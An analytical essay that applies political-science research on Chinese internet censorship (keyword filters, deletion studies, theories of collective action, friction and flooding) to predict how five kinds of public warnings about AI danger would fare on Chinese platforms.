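# What Research on Chinese Internet Censorship Predicts About Online Warnings of AI Danger

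## How online speech is controlled in China, and the kinds of AI warning

The Chinese state uses laws, network filters and company practices to limit what people in mainland China can read and publish online. These limits apply to more than a billion internet users. Freedom House, a US organisation that grades countries on political freedom, gave China 9 points out of 100 for internet freedom in 2025, including none of the 40 points for users' rights.

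Since about 2011, political scientists have studied which posts Chinese censors remove. Their findings are relevant to a newer kind of speech, the AI warning. An AI warning is any public statement that artificial intelligence causes or may cause serious harm, from job loss to human extinction. Most of this research predates the current worry about AI and does not mention it, so applying the findings to AI warnings is an inference.

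*The Locknet* (Batke and Edelson, 2025), a study for the magazine ChinaFile, divides China's control of online speech into three layers that can all apply to a single post: network filters, censorship by platforms, and the law with its punishments.

### One post, from phone to public

Suppose a woman in Wuhan hears that an American researcher fears people will lose control of AI, and wants to write about it on Weibo, a microblogging service like X.

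She may have trouble even reading the researcher's article. If it is on a foreign site, her request has to cross the Great Firewall, hundreds or perhaps thousands of devices that inspect traffic entering and leaving the country and break connections that carry unwanted content. Computer scientists have repeatedly found that between 3 and 25 percent of "sensitive" traffic gets through even when nobody tries to disguise it. This is one reason scholars speak of porous censorship, meaning that determined people can get around the controls but most people do not bother. The firewall no longer matters when she writes a Weibo post, because a post travelling from one Chinese city to another never crosses it.

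To post, she needs an account tied to her real identity. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, bars platforms from serving users who don't provide their real identity. Since July 2025 the government has also run its own online ID, nominally voluntary, which identifies a person across many services. Some people censor themselves at this point. In a 2015 survey of more than 2,000 people, nearly 25 percent said they had several times changed what they meant to write to avoid the censors, and almost 7 percent said they had done this many times.

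When she presses the button, software checks the text against the platform's list of banned keywords. If it finds a match, it removes the post or sends it to a human reviewer. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, cite an employee of a major Chinese search engine who explained in 2024 that some terms are sensitive only in combination. "Concentration camp", for example, is sensitive only next to "Xinjiang", the region where China has detained Uyghurs. By the same logic, "superintelligence" would probably pass on its own but might not pass beside the name of a national leader. The employee did not discuss this second example, which is a guess based on how the lists work.

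If the filter catches her post, she may never find out. By 2012 Weibo had begun to "camouflage" such posts, showing them as normal to their authors while hiding them from everyone else. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi Jinping and immortality. The message appeared on the user's desktop but disappeared from their phone, and the colleague never received it.

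Human reviewers check what the software flags. The search-engine employee said that a front-line reviewer handles more than 10,000 items a day, and that the second-line staff who check the front line's work handle around 50,000. In an eight-hour shift, a front-line reviewer would have less than three seconds per item. This is one person's account, but if it is even roughly right, reviewers don't have time to weigh an argument about an AI's goals, and presumably look for names, places and slogans.

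Moderators also delete posts after publication. Sandy Lu, who tracks Weibo for the firm Two Six Technologies, finds that 2 to 3 percent of the posts she monitors disappear, and says that moderators target the sensitive posts with the highest engagement. Her figure cannot be generalized to Chinese social media as a whole, because the posts she monitors are not a representative sample and the figure excludes posts that filters blocked before publication.

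Even when a post stays up, platforms control how readers can find it. The main rules are provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the chief internet regulator, put into force in March 2020. Hao gives them in English in *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*. Article 6 lists illegal content, which platforms may not carry, including anything "harming the honor or interests of the State" and rumours that disturb economic or social order. Article 7 lists "adverse" content, such as exaggerated headlines, improper comments on disasters, and anything else that has a bad effect on the online environment. Platforms must resist adverse content in general, and Article 11 requires them to keep it off home pages, trending-search lists and popular recommendations. Article 12 extends these duties to recommendation algorithms.

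Search engines also filter results. Researchers in 2023 found that some keyword combinations returned no results at all, while others returned results only from approved sources. Our writer's post could therefore stay up on her own page and reach almost nobody. Platforms may also hide a whole account from everyone but its owner, though researchers have not documented this rigorously.

Under Article 34 of the provisions, a platform can also penalize an account by warning the user, restricting the account's functions, suspending its updates or closing it. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) reports that Weibo permanently banned Zhou Xiaoxuan, the best-known figure of China's #MeToo movement. Platforms also report users to the authorities. Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller found in 2021 that companies' decisions about whom to report depended more on a user's influence and the spread of a post than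 on the post's topic.

Punishment can escalate beyond the platform. In *Meatspace*, Batke and Edelson describe police "invitations to tea", which can mean hours of questioning, and the harsher penalties of fines, detention and prison. Most people who break the rules never face any of this, but they know they could.

### Why companies do most of the work

Private companies carried out nearly every step so far, because they are legally liable if they fail to act. Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to stop banned information as soon as they discover it, delete it, keep records and report it. Under Article 69, as amended from January 2026, a platform that fails to do so faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) where the consequences are exceptionally severe. Even the maximum fine is a small sum for the largest internet companies.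 The more serious threat is that regulators can use the same article to suspend the business, shut the app or revoke the licence.

The state sends companies orders about particular cases but no complete list of what to ban. Each company writes its own blocklist, which is why studies keep finding different lists on different platforms. Batke and Edelson think this makes sense for Beijing, because companies could use an official list as an excuse for leaving up anything not on it, whereas companies that have to guess tend to delete too much.

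Platforms also have a reason to censor less, because lively argument keeps users on the site. Miller, who examined censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo, concluded that platforms sometimes disobey orders when obeying would drive users away. The CAC seems to suspect this too, since in 2020 it hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build a system that posts forbidden material on commercial platforms and tests how they respond. How one platform treats an AI warning is therefore weak evidence of how another would, and a deletion may reflect a company's caution more than a decision by the central government.

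### What has changed since the classic studies

The best-known research describes an older internet. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011. They argued that censors targeted posts with collective action potential, meaning a link to real gatherings outside state control, rather than criticism as such. Sina's blog service supplied 59 percent of the posts, and the rest came from smaller sites, many of them local forums. Individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors, who read posts mostly by hand. The study excluded short, Weibo-style posts.

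Much of the conversation has since moved to a few large services: Weibo, the messaging app WeChat, the video apps Douyin and Kuaishou, and RedNote, which resembles Instagram. A Chinese outlet reported in 2019 that Douyin's owner, ByteDance, had more than three thousand censors in one city. The CAC now has fewer companies to supervise and can reach far more users through each one, and there are probably fewer lax local forums where an awkward post can survive.

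Automated censorship has also improved. King and colleagues had a low opinion of keyword filters, which users could evade with homophones, words that sound like the banned ones. In 2015, posts that used homophones still stayed online three times longer than similar posts that didn't. By 2021, the search company Baidu and WeChat's owner, Tencent, were checking for homophones, and WeChat had been scanning images since at least 2017. Large platforms now check posts as they arrive, using language models, sentiment analysis and image recognition, so a larger share of removals happens before anyone has read the post.

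People are still involved in censorship. Between 2015 and 2022, companies posted more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship work, and researchers found no sign that technical advances affected the hiring. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, points to what scholars call the authoritarian data problem. The more thoroughly a state silences dissent, the fewer examples of dissent its software has to learn from. New slogans and coded phrases can escape detection for a while. New vocabulary about AI risk probably can too, until someone decides it is a problem and adds it to a censorship list.

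Censorship has also become harder to detect. In 2011 a deleted page usually carried a notice, so King and colleagues could easily tell censorship from a technical fault. Platforms have since dropped many of these notices. In 2016 WeChat stopped telling users when their messages were blocked, and some search engines removed their disclaimers. A researcher who repeated the 2011 study today would miss some of the censorship.

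The rules have tightened under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012. The CAC has been the dominant regulator since 2014. Its 2020 provisions hold ordinary users to a list of "adverse" content that seems to derive from older rules for broadcasters and professional creators. Individual users are also increasingly punished. A 2021 study found more published reports of penalties against internet users in the first four months of 2019 than in any whole year from 2014 to 2018.

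In September 2025 the regulator began a two-month campaign whose targets included "promoting fear and anxiety" and excessive pessimism, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's War on Negative Energy*. Index on Censorship, a group that campaigns for free expression, reports that the campaign was used against three high-profile influencers.

### Five kinds of AI warning

A warning about AI can be a philosopher's essay or a notice of where to meet on Saturday, and the system just described has no reason to treat the two alike. AI warnings fall into five kinds, each with an invented example:

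1. Abstract warnings about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) or loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system). "Once a machine can outthink all of us, we may not get a second chance to switch it off."
2. Complaints about products and companies. "The driving assistant in my new car braked for no reason on the motorway, and the maker tells me it was my fault."
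3. Warnings about jobs and livelihoods. "The software will be doing my accounts job in two years, and I have fifteen years left on the mortgage."
4. Criticism of Chinese AI policy, of the state's own use of AI, or of China's part in an AI race. "Our leaders are so afraid of losing to America that they are building something nobody can control."
5. Calls to organise or protest. "All drivers: nine o'clock on Saturday, outside the driverless-taxi depot, bring your licence."

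Real posts mix these kinds of warning. If the accountant in the third example added one sentence about who in government let this happen, the post would fall under the fourth kind.

The published rules cover some of the five kinds of warning more clearly than others. Neither list in the 2020 provisions names warnings about AI, so the first kind isn't clearly covered, although a regulator could call talk of extinction "fear and anxiety". Complaints about companies are subject to a more specific rule. The newsletter Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026) translates a CAC order for a two-month campaign against "malicious hyping" of information about businesses, including negative information around share listings and product launches. The order could cover an angry post about a new car's software in the week the car goes on sale.

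People in China openly worry about losing jobs to AI. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) covered this in August, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* that the official trade union newspaper had warned that 70 million jobs face displacement. In October the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, considers such a plain call to slow adoption new, but judges that official policy still strongly favours spreading AI. This official concern probably makes it somewhat safer for other people to raise the subject, but we can't infer from it what happens to a post by a worker who has just lost a job and names the employer.

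In Freedom House's 2025 report, the nearest precedent for the fourth kind of warning is criticism of the new online ID, a state technology policy. Censors removed this criticism. For the fifth kind, the report's extreme case is that of six activists who received prison terms of 3 to 12 years for organising an opposition party, largely online. In a milder case, investors protested online and in the street in July 2024 against a change that would have hurt them, and the government weakened the change.

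If a warning of any of the five kinds stays online, that is only limited evidence that the authorities tolerate it. Batke and Edelson give five reasons why content may remain available in China: the authorities like it, have not noticed it, do not care enough about it, do not want to accept the downsides of blocking it, or lack the means to block it. Only the first and third amount to willing tolerance. An essay on superintelligence with two hundred readers may be online because the authorities have not noticed it, and they could remove it if it reached two million. Censors can also limit a post's readership without removing it, for example through friction, which makes information tedious to reach, or flooding, which buries it under other material.

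## Theories of what censors remove, and what they predict for AI warnings

The Chinese authorities rarely explain why a particular post disappears, so political scientists have proposed theories of what censors are trying to prevent and compared them with what censors delete. In all of these theories, the rulers' final aim is to stay in power. The theories differ on what threatens that aim, so they make different predictions about which AI warnings will survive.

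### Criticism or crowds

The older explanation, which King and colleagues call state critique theory, is that censors remove criticism of the state, its leaders or its policies. The argument is roughly that such criticism turns readers against the people in power, which makes those readers more likely to act. Censors therefore remove it to make public discussion as a whole look more favourable.

If this is right, whether censors delete an AI warning depends mainly on whom it blames. They would likely leave up an essay about machines that outthink humans, because it blames nobody in Beijing, but delete a post that accuses China's leaders of racing America to build a machine nobody can control, even if the post proposes no action.

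King and colleagues argue instead that censors target collective action potential. They point out that protests preceded regime change in East Germany, elsewhere in Eastern Europe and in the Middle East. China also has many protests. The sociologist Sun Liping estimated that there were 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010, and superiors consider the number in an area when they evaluate its officials. On this view, people who complain separately pose little danger, and leaders can learn from their complaints what needs fixing. The danger comes when people act together and someone other than the government leads them. The theory therefore predicts that censors will remove discussion of such action whether the posts attack the government or praise it.

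King and colleagues counted an event as having collective action potential only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- It involves protest or organised crowds outside the internet.
- It relates to people who have organised or incited collective action on the ground before.
- It relates to nationalism, or nationalist feeling, that has led to protest or collective action in the past.

Censors can remove posts about crowds even when the crowds aren't political. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a false rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation set off a rush on salt in Zhejiang province. Censors removed many of the posts about the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the state. They can also remove posts about organisers who aren't dissidents. On a local website in Wenzhou, censors removed all the posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist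 whom the central government supported. King and colleagues think the likely reason was his record as an organiser, which included founding a group with more than 400 members.

The theory covers only posts about an actual event of one of the three types. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) do not expect censors to remove every post that could lead to collective action, since almost any issue could lead to protest. A report that laid-off workers have gathered at a factory gate qualifies, but a prediction that AI will leave millions of people angry and out of work does not, even though angry people sometimes protest. This narrow definition also makes the theory testable, because without it a defender could explain away any deletion by saying that the post might eventually have caused trouble.

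Online discussion of a subject usually runs at a steady level and then jumps when something happens. King and colleagues call such a jump a volume burst. They think that censors identify the event behind a burst and, if it has collective action potential, remove all the posts about it without judging whether each one could stir people up. Two reviewers would often disagree about whether a post could do so, but they can easily agree on whether it is about a particular event, such as a riot. A neutral report may also be as risky as a call to join in, because people are more willing to protest once they know that others are protesting. King and colleagues have no evidence on whether someone in government wrote these rules or they emerged from the habits of many censors.

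Censors could therefore remove an AI warning because of its timing. Suppose taxi drivers gather to protest against driverless taxis. That week, censors would likely remove a post about the protest even if it defended the driverless taxis and called the drivers fools. They would likely leave up an essay on superintelligence, because their target is the event, not AI in general. King and colleagues give the example of Zengcheng, where migrant workers rioted in 2011 and censors had to separate posts about the riots from posts about the local lychee harvest. A hurried reviewer or a keyword filter might not make such distinctions as reliably.

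In 2013 the same researchers also examined two cases just outside their definition, a photo campaign against child abuse that spread only online and a street protest in Hong Kong, outside the mainland. Censors did not remove posts about either at a clearly higher rate than posts on ordinary news. By analogy, an online petition about superintelligence should survive, and so should news of a demonstration outside an American AI company. But these cases are more than a decade old, and the authorities have tightened the rules since.

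As exceptions to their theory, King and colleagues expect censors to remove pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, whether or not anyone is gathering. The exception for criticism of censors covers one kind of AI warning, posts complaining that the state uses AI to delete people's messages. Both theories predict that censors will remove such posts.

### Why a ruler might want bad news in print

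King and colleagues suggest that rulers tolerate criticism, though most presumably dislike it, because severe online criticism of a local leader is valuable information. The central government can replace the leader with someone more competent, and people will see that it responds to them. Such a response probably does more to prevent protest than slanting the news would.

Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model of the press. A regime can gain from letting journalists investigate lower officials, provided that it adjusts the amount of reporting to the level of social tension. An earlier version, Lorentzen's *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), sets out the order of events:

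1. The central government decides how many negative reports it will allow, what it will pay local officials, and how severely it will punish an official whose area appears in a negative report.
2. Officials who have an opportunity for corruption decide whether to take it.
3. National conditions, such as growth and inequality, turn out well or badly. Call their badness *s*, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody can observe directly.
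4. Each community does well or badly. Under a corrupt official, the chance of doing badly is *s*. Under an honest one it is lower, (1 − *b*) × *s*, where *b* measures how much honesty helps.
5. Journalists report on communities that are doing badly until they reach the government's limit, and then stop.
6. The government punishes the officials whose areas appeared in the reports.
7. Each community decides whether to revolt. The more communities join, the likelier the revolt is to succeed.

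When journalists report on a larger share of the places where things have gone wrong, corrupt officials are more likely to be exposed, so the government can deter corruption with milder punishments. But unhappy communities also learn from these reports how many others are unhappy, which they need to know before they risk a revolt.

To illustrate how the limit helps with invented numbers, suppose a country has 100 counties and revolt is worth the risk only if at least 60 of them are unhappy. The government allows 20 negative reports. If only 12 appear, everyone knows that 12 counties are unhappy, and nobody revolts. If 20 appear, the true number could be 20 or 90. An unhappy county can't tell, and it stays quiet as long as the odds look poor on average. If the government had allowed 58 reports and all of them appeared, readers would know that at least 58 counties were unhappy, and they would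 probably revolt. So a government that wants to use the press without risking a revolt should set the limit as high as it can while still leaving people too unsure to act. But once reports reach the limit, the government doesn't know the true number either.

The government in Lorentzen's model could instead allow complete press freedom and accept some risk of revolt, or censor heavily and tolerate corruption. Partial censorship is most attractive when corruption is seriously damaging the economy and the rulers have a lot to lose if they are overthrown.

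The arrangement fails if journalists can report on the state of the whole country, because that would reveal *s* directly, so penetrating criticism of the national government must never appear. Chinese journalists already follow such a rule, which Lorentzen quotes as "swat flies but don't beat tigers". Lorentzen also notes that the authorities at first allowed reporting on the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, slave labour in brick kilns and the SARS epidemic, but later stopped it. This fits the model, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that officials react late to news that embarrasses them.

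Of the five kinds of AI warning, the model applies most directly to warnings about jobs. A report that software has replaced the clerks at one insurance office reveals only a local misfortune, but a reliable count of everyone who has lost a job to AI would come close to revealing *s*. The model therefore predicts that censors will allow scattered stories of AI layoffs, become stricter as the stories accumulate, and be strictest when unemployment is already high. The official trade union newspaper's warning that 70 million jobs face displacement doesn't contradict this prediction, because the figure, though national, is a forecast and not a count of people who are already unhappy.

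Under the model, the central government also has a reason to tolerate complaints about a driverless-taxi crash if they expose a careless city regulator. Lorentzen observes that most investigative reports draw objections only from the local governments they criticize, but the model treats the central government as a single actor and assumes that local governments have no control over the press. A city that has invited in a robotaxi company may press local websites to remove complaints that Beijing would tolerate.

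Superintelligence hardly fits the model. An essay about it exposes no corrupt official and does not reveal how many people are unhappy, so the ruler neither gains nor loses much by letting it be published. Leaders who fear an AI disaster may want experts to speak up, but they rely less on public posts to hear from them, because a leading AI scientist can usually reach an official in private, while an unhappy villager often can't.

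### Complaints about results and challenges to the Party

*The Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao 2018) argues that censors treat performance challenges differently from political challenges. Performance challenges are complaints that the government has failed to deliver something, such as clean air, good schools or support for the unemployed. The government can answer them by improving its work, and it would look worse if it covered them up. Political challenges, such as demands for multi-party elections, question the Communist Party's leading role. The Party cannot meet those demands without giving up power, so censors remove them. King and colleagues' theories do not make this distinction. State critique theory predicts that censors will remove both kinds of challenge, while collective action theory predicts that they will leave both up.

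This helps explain cases that collective action theory explains poorly. Censors quickly removed the news that a primary school pupil had written to Xi Jinping with advice about his weight. The letter wasn't going to start a protest, but it invited people to laugh at the head of the Party. Shao also mentions *Under the Dome*, an environmental documentary that censors removed after it had drawn hundreds of millions of views. That case doesn't fit Shao's theory well either, because complaints about pollution are complaints about the government's performance.

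To test the idea, Shao asked Chinese journalists and editors to rate the sensitivity of 22 invented news stories from 1 (anyone may report it) to 7 (nobody may mention it). Different people read slightly different versions of each story. In one story, for example, a corrupt official was either a provincial department head or a central government minister. Among the 59 people in the main analysis, a stronger political challenge raised the rating by 1.26 points, and a link to collective action raised it by 1.50. A stronger performance challenge had no detectable effect by itself but raised the rating by about 0.8 points when the political challenge was also strong.

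These judgements about stories that never ran come from a small group of volunteers, mostly from commercial media, who know the rules from daily work but are not censors. Still, Shao makes a good point about the evidence for the rival theory. Three of the four collective action events in King and colleagues' posting experiment (unrest in Xinjiang, a self-immolation over Tibet, and an album by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei) also challenged the Party politically, so censors might have been reacting to either feature. The fourth, a village protest over land, posed little political challenge, but censors removed posts about it at a clearly higher rate too. This suggests that collective action matters in its own right, though it may not be the only thing that matters.

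Under Shao's distinction, "The retraining scheme for laid-off clerks is useless" is a performance challenge and should survive. The post about racing America is at much greater risk because it attacks the judgement of the national leadership, and Shao treats criticism as more political the closer its target is to the top of the Party. By the same reasoning, an essay on superintelligence is safe unless its author argues that one-party rule makes a disaster more likely.

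### Hiding a warning without removing it

Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote both studies with King, has a theory mainly about the methods of censorship. She starts from the fact that Chinese censorship is porous. A determined reader can buy a VPN, which carries traffic past the Great Firewall, or hunt for a copy of a deleted post. In *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that these gaps serve the government well.

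In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) divides censorship into three methods. Fear means threatening people with punishment so that they censor themselves. Friction means making information slower, more expensive or more tedious to reach without putting it off limits. Examples include blocking a website and deleting some of the posts about an event, which makes readers look harder for the rest. Flooding means publishing so much other material that the unwanted information has to compete with it for attention. Government workers do this by posting on social media under false names, and newspapers do it by running the same story on instruction.

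According to the friction argument, a small inconvenience is enough to put most readers off, because people have little time, most are not very interested in politics, and the internet always offers something else to read. In *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), the dissertation behind the book, Roberts gives the example of Google, which stopped filtering its Chinese search results in 2010. The government blocked Google's Hong Kong search site on the mainland and slowed its other services, letting through only about a quarter of requests to its email. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost 25 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013. Many of the young people Roberts met that summer did not know the government was behind the delays. The case isn't a clean test of friction, because outright blocking played a part and some observers thought Google was already losing to its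 Chinese rival, Baidu.

An invented example shows how much a little friction could reduce the readership of an AI warning. Suppose that 1,000 people have some interest in an essay about loss of control. The time they are willing to spend reaching it is spread evenly from zero for the least interested to 10 minutes for the most interested. Each person reads the essay if reaching it takes less time than they are willing to spend. If it takes *t* minutes, the number of readers is 1,000 × (10 − *t*) / 10.

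When the essay comes up in an ordinary search and takes 1 minute to reach, 900 people read it. If the platform drops it from the search results, readers have to ask a friend for the link, which takes 6 minutes, and only 400 people read it. The essay is still online, but the extra five minutes reduce its readership by more than half.

The remaining 400 are the people who care most: AI researchers, students who already follow the subject, and people who are very worried about it. The 500 who dropped out were mildly curious and might have learned something new. So the essay now circulates mainly among people who already know the argument.

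Flooding and crises change how much effort people will make to reach the essay. If amusing videos fill everyone's feed and halve the time people will spend looking for it, the keenest reader will spend only 5 minutes. The essay then gets 800 readers if it takes 1 minute to reach and none if it takes 6. If an AI system has just caused a serious accident, people may be willing to spend twice as long as usual, up to 20 minutes, and then 700 will read the essay even if it takes 6 minutes to reach.

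Real interest is unlikely to vary so evenly. If most people care very little, the first minute will drive away far more than 100 of them. The effort required also varies. A student who reads English and already has a VPN may need one minute, while a retired accountant may need an hour. For this reason, Roberts compares the firewall to a regressive tax. The people who get past it tend to be younger, richer and better educated than those who don't.

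A complete ban, if it worked, would leave the essay with no readers. Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, asked Roberts why the government slows access instead of stopping it. Roberts pointed first to the economy, since a country that trades, travels and does research with the rest of the world cannot easily seal itself off. The central government also needs information from the provinces to uncover corruption, as Lorentzen also argues. And too much repression can backfire, because people who notice censorship are often angry, and some become curious about what the government is hiding. They may not notice friction, since a slow page could just be a technical fault.

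In the invented example, a ban would antagonize the 400 keenest readers, who are the most likely to notice it and the best able to get around it. Friction lets them keep reading the essay but cuts them off from the wider public. *Censored* describes this division between a sceptical elite and everyone else as one of the main political benefits of porous censorship.

The government still uses fear, but selectively. In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), Roberts explains that the government can't easily make credible threats against everyone with an internet connection, but journalists and activists are few enough to intimidate. The same AI warning may therefore be treated differently depending on who posts it. A well-known professor with two million followers has to consider the risk of punishment, while an unknown accountant is more likely just to find that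 nobody sees the post.

Friction should work best on abstract warnings about superintelligence, because few readers feel an urgent need for them. Someone who thinks a car's software might kill them, or who expects to lose a job next month, will search for longer. On those subjects, the authorities would probably have to rely more on flooding. Roberts's dissertation describes a local government that responded to controversy over a chemical plant by finding favourable scientific studies, giving them to as many newspapers as possible, and hiring experts to post in online forums. A government worried about AI layoffs could spread positive stories about new jobs in the same way.

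Leaving information scattered is another form of friction. Roberts gives the example of lead poisoning in China, where the extent of the problem was hard to establish because the victims lived far apart and some hospitals refused to test for it. The extent of AI layoffs could stay unclear in the same way if individual stories remained online but nobody could combine them into a total.

Roberts's claims are about what people read. She told Chen that she could not say much about how censorship affects people's opinions or whether they protest, because those effects are very hard to measure. So even if friction keeps most people in China from reading about loss of control, it doesn't follow that reading about it would have worried them.

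### Where the predictions differ

The theories differ most over criticism of national AI policy that mobilizes nobody. Suppose the government announces a plan to speed up AI development. One user praises it, another calls it reckless, and neither post leads people to gather. State critique theory predicts that censors will remove the criticism more often than the praise. Collective action theory predicts no difference. On Lorentzen's account, the criticism is at risk of removal because its target is national, while criticism of how clumsily a city carried out the plan would be safer. On Shao's account, the risk depends on whether the critic says that the plan is working badly or that the Party's leaders are unfit to decide.

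The theories' main disagreement reverses when a protest targets a private company. If drivers call for a gathering outside a robotaxi depot and blame only the company, state critique theory gives censors no reason to act, because the drivers have not criticized the state. Collective action theory predicts that censors will remove the call and all other posts about the gathering, including those that side with the company.

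These differences suggest what would count against each theory. State critique theory would be weaker if harsh attacks on AI policy stayed online as often as praise for it. Collective action theory would be weaker if censors regularly removed such attacks when nobody had gathered, or if they removed only the drivers' side of the argument during a protest. It would count against Lorentzen if censors allowed as many reports of AI layoffs in a bad year as in a good one, and against Shao if they removed complaints about retraining schemes as often as attacks on the Party's leadership.

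Roberts would be wrong about friction if burying an essay in search results barely reduced its readership. A block that increased readership would not be enough to refute her, because Hobbs and Roberts (2018) argue in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that this can happen when a government suddenly blocks something people are used to reading. An increase would count against her only if quiet, gradual obstacles caused it. All of these tests would require removal rates or readership figures for many comparable posts.

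The table's last column gives the method of control that is most likely under Roberts's account, whether or not censors also delete the post.

| Kind of AI warning | State critique | Collective action potential | Lorentzen | Shao | Roberts: likely method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence and loss of control | Survives unless it blames the Chinese state | Survives | No clear prediction | Survives unless it questions Party rule | Friction, with fear for famous authors |
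| Products and companies | Survives if it blames only the company | Survives until customers gather | Survives in limited numbers if it exposes local failings | Survives | Flooding, because worried owners will search |
| Jobs and livelihoods | Survives unless it blames policy | Survives until workers gather | Scattered cases survive, fewer in bad times | Survives | Flooding, and keeping cases scattered |
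| Criticism of AI policy, with no mobilization | **Removed** | **Survives**, unless it attacks the censors | Local criticism survives, national criticism is at risk | Complaints about results survive, challenges to the Party do not | Friction for most people, fear for prominent critics |
| Calls to organise or protest | Removed only if they criticize the state | Removed, with all other posts about the event | Probably removed, though the model does not cover them | Removed | Fear for organisers, friction for everyone else |

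## Studies that tracked deleted posts

To choose between these theories, researchers need to know what share of comparable posts the censors remove. They usually download posts soon after people publish them, then check each address later to see whether the post is still there. King and colleagues did this with posts they collected in 2011. Their results are the best-known evidence that Chinese censors tolerate a good deal of criticism, though several later studies dispute or qualify those results.

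### How to measure a deletion rate

King and colleagues chose 85 topics in advance. They expected some to be highly sensitive (the artist Ai Weiwei), some moderately sensitive (the one-child policy) and some hardly sensitive (an online game). For each topic they picked keywords and collected the matching posts over six months. This gave them 3,674,698 posts, from which they drew 127,283 at random for closer analysis. They had to download posts quickly, because in three cases that they monitored almost continuously, most deletions came within 24 hours of posting.

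Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts. A topic's expected sensitivity predicted removal poorly. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on highly sensitive topics, 17 percent on moderately sensitive ones and 16 percent on the least sensitive.

Timing was a much better guide. The researchers counted the daily posts on each topic and looked for bursts in volume. Their statistical procedure gave almost the same results as simply flagging any period when volume was more than three standard deviations above its level in the rest of the six months. The standard deviation measures how much a number usually varies. If a topic normally draws 100 posts a day with a standard deviation of 20, a burst begins above 160. They found 87 bursts across 67 of the 85 topics.

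They then read the posts in each burst, identified the event behind it, and assigned it to one of five classes: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy, or other news. As a check, two people who knew Chinese politics independently classified all 87 events and disagreed about only one, in which students threw shoes at Fang Binxing, the architect of the Great Firewall.

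For each burst, the researchers calculated a "censorship magnitude", the percentage of posts deleted during the burst minus the percentage of posts on the same topic deleted outside any burst. This separates the effect of the event from the effect of the topic. Suppose censors delete 4 percent of posts about driverless taxis in ordinary weeks and 31 percent in the week of a drivers' protest. The censorship magnitude of the protest is then 27 percentage points.

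The average magnitude was 27 points for events with collective action potential, −1 for policy events and −4 for other news. So when people rushed to discuss a newly announced government policy, censors removed about the same share of posts as in a quiet week.

These averages don't yet show whether censors singled out the critics. To find out, the researchers had native speakers sort a small set of posts into critical, supportive and neutral ones. Software then used this set to estimate the share of critical posts among the deleted posts and among the surviving posts. Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing conditional probabilities, turns those shares into the number they wanted:

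P(deleted | critical) = P(critical | deleted) × P(deleted) / [P(critical | deleted) × P(deleted) + P(critical | surviving) × P(surviving)]

For example, suppose 1,000 posts discuss an event and censors delete 200 of them. If 30 percent of both the deleted and the surviving posts are critical, censors have deleted 60 of 300 critical posts, or 20 percent, the same as the overall rate. If 60 percent of the deleted posts are critical and the surviving share is still 30 percent, censors have deleted 120 of 360 critical posts, or 33 percent, and critical posts are more likely than others to be deleted.

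In the actual data, critics of the state appeared to face no extra risk of deletion. For three events with collective action potential (Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolitions), censors deleted about 80 percent of posts that criticized the state and about the same share of posts that supported it. For three policy topics (the one-child policy, corruption and rising food prices), they deleted about 10 percent of each. A random sample of posts from all the bursts showed the same pattern.

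Some of the surviving posts were very harsh. One blogger called a city government in Shaanxi province shameless and greedy and wrote that its officials all had mistresses. Another accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy and mentioned the Tiananmen crackdown. But censors deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for people who lose their homes.

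These results support what collective action theory predicts for AI warnings, but the percentages come from blogs and forums in 2011, so they are not a forecast for Weibo today.

Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions to the pattern. Censors deleted these posts at a high rate throughout the six months, with or without a burst.

Deletion rates also sometimes changed before an event became public. The earlier trend implied that censors would be deleting about 10 percent of posts about Ai Weiwei by the day police arrested him, but they were deleting more than twice that share. The researchers think officials had decided on the arrest about five days ahead. They found similar early changes before a peace agreement with Vietnam and before the demotion of a police chief in a major political scandal. This is weak evidence because there are only three cases, all examined in hindsight.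 If the pattern holds, posts about an AI company could start to disappear because of a decision the public hasn't heard about yet.

### The salt rush and other scares

The closest parallel to an AI scare in the 2011 data is the rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The false rumour that caused it was among the events with the highest censorship magnitude.

News that China was putting its own nuclear programme on hold was among the events with the least censorship. Both the news and the rumour involved the danger of nuclear power, and the news was arguably more political because it concerned a national government decision. The important difference seems to be that the rumour sent crowds to the shops.

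Similarly, censorship magnitude was very low for posts about the environmental regulator's new rules on lead but very high for posts about lead poisoning in one part of Jiangsu province. The Jiangsu posts described how pollution from battery factories had made children ill and how hospitals had refused to give patients their test results. In January 2011, villagers had gathered at a battery factory to demand answers.

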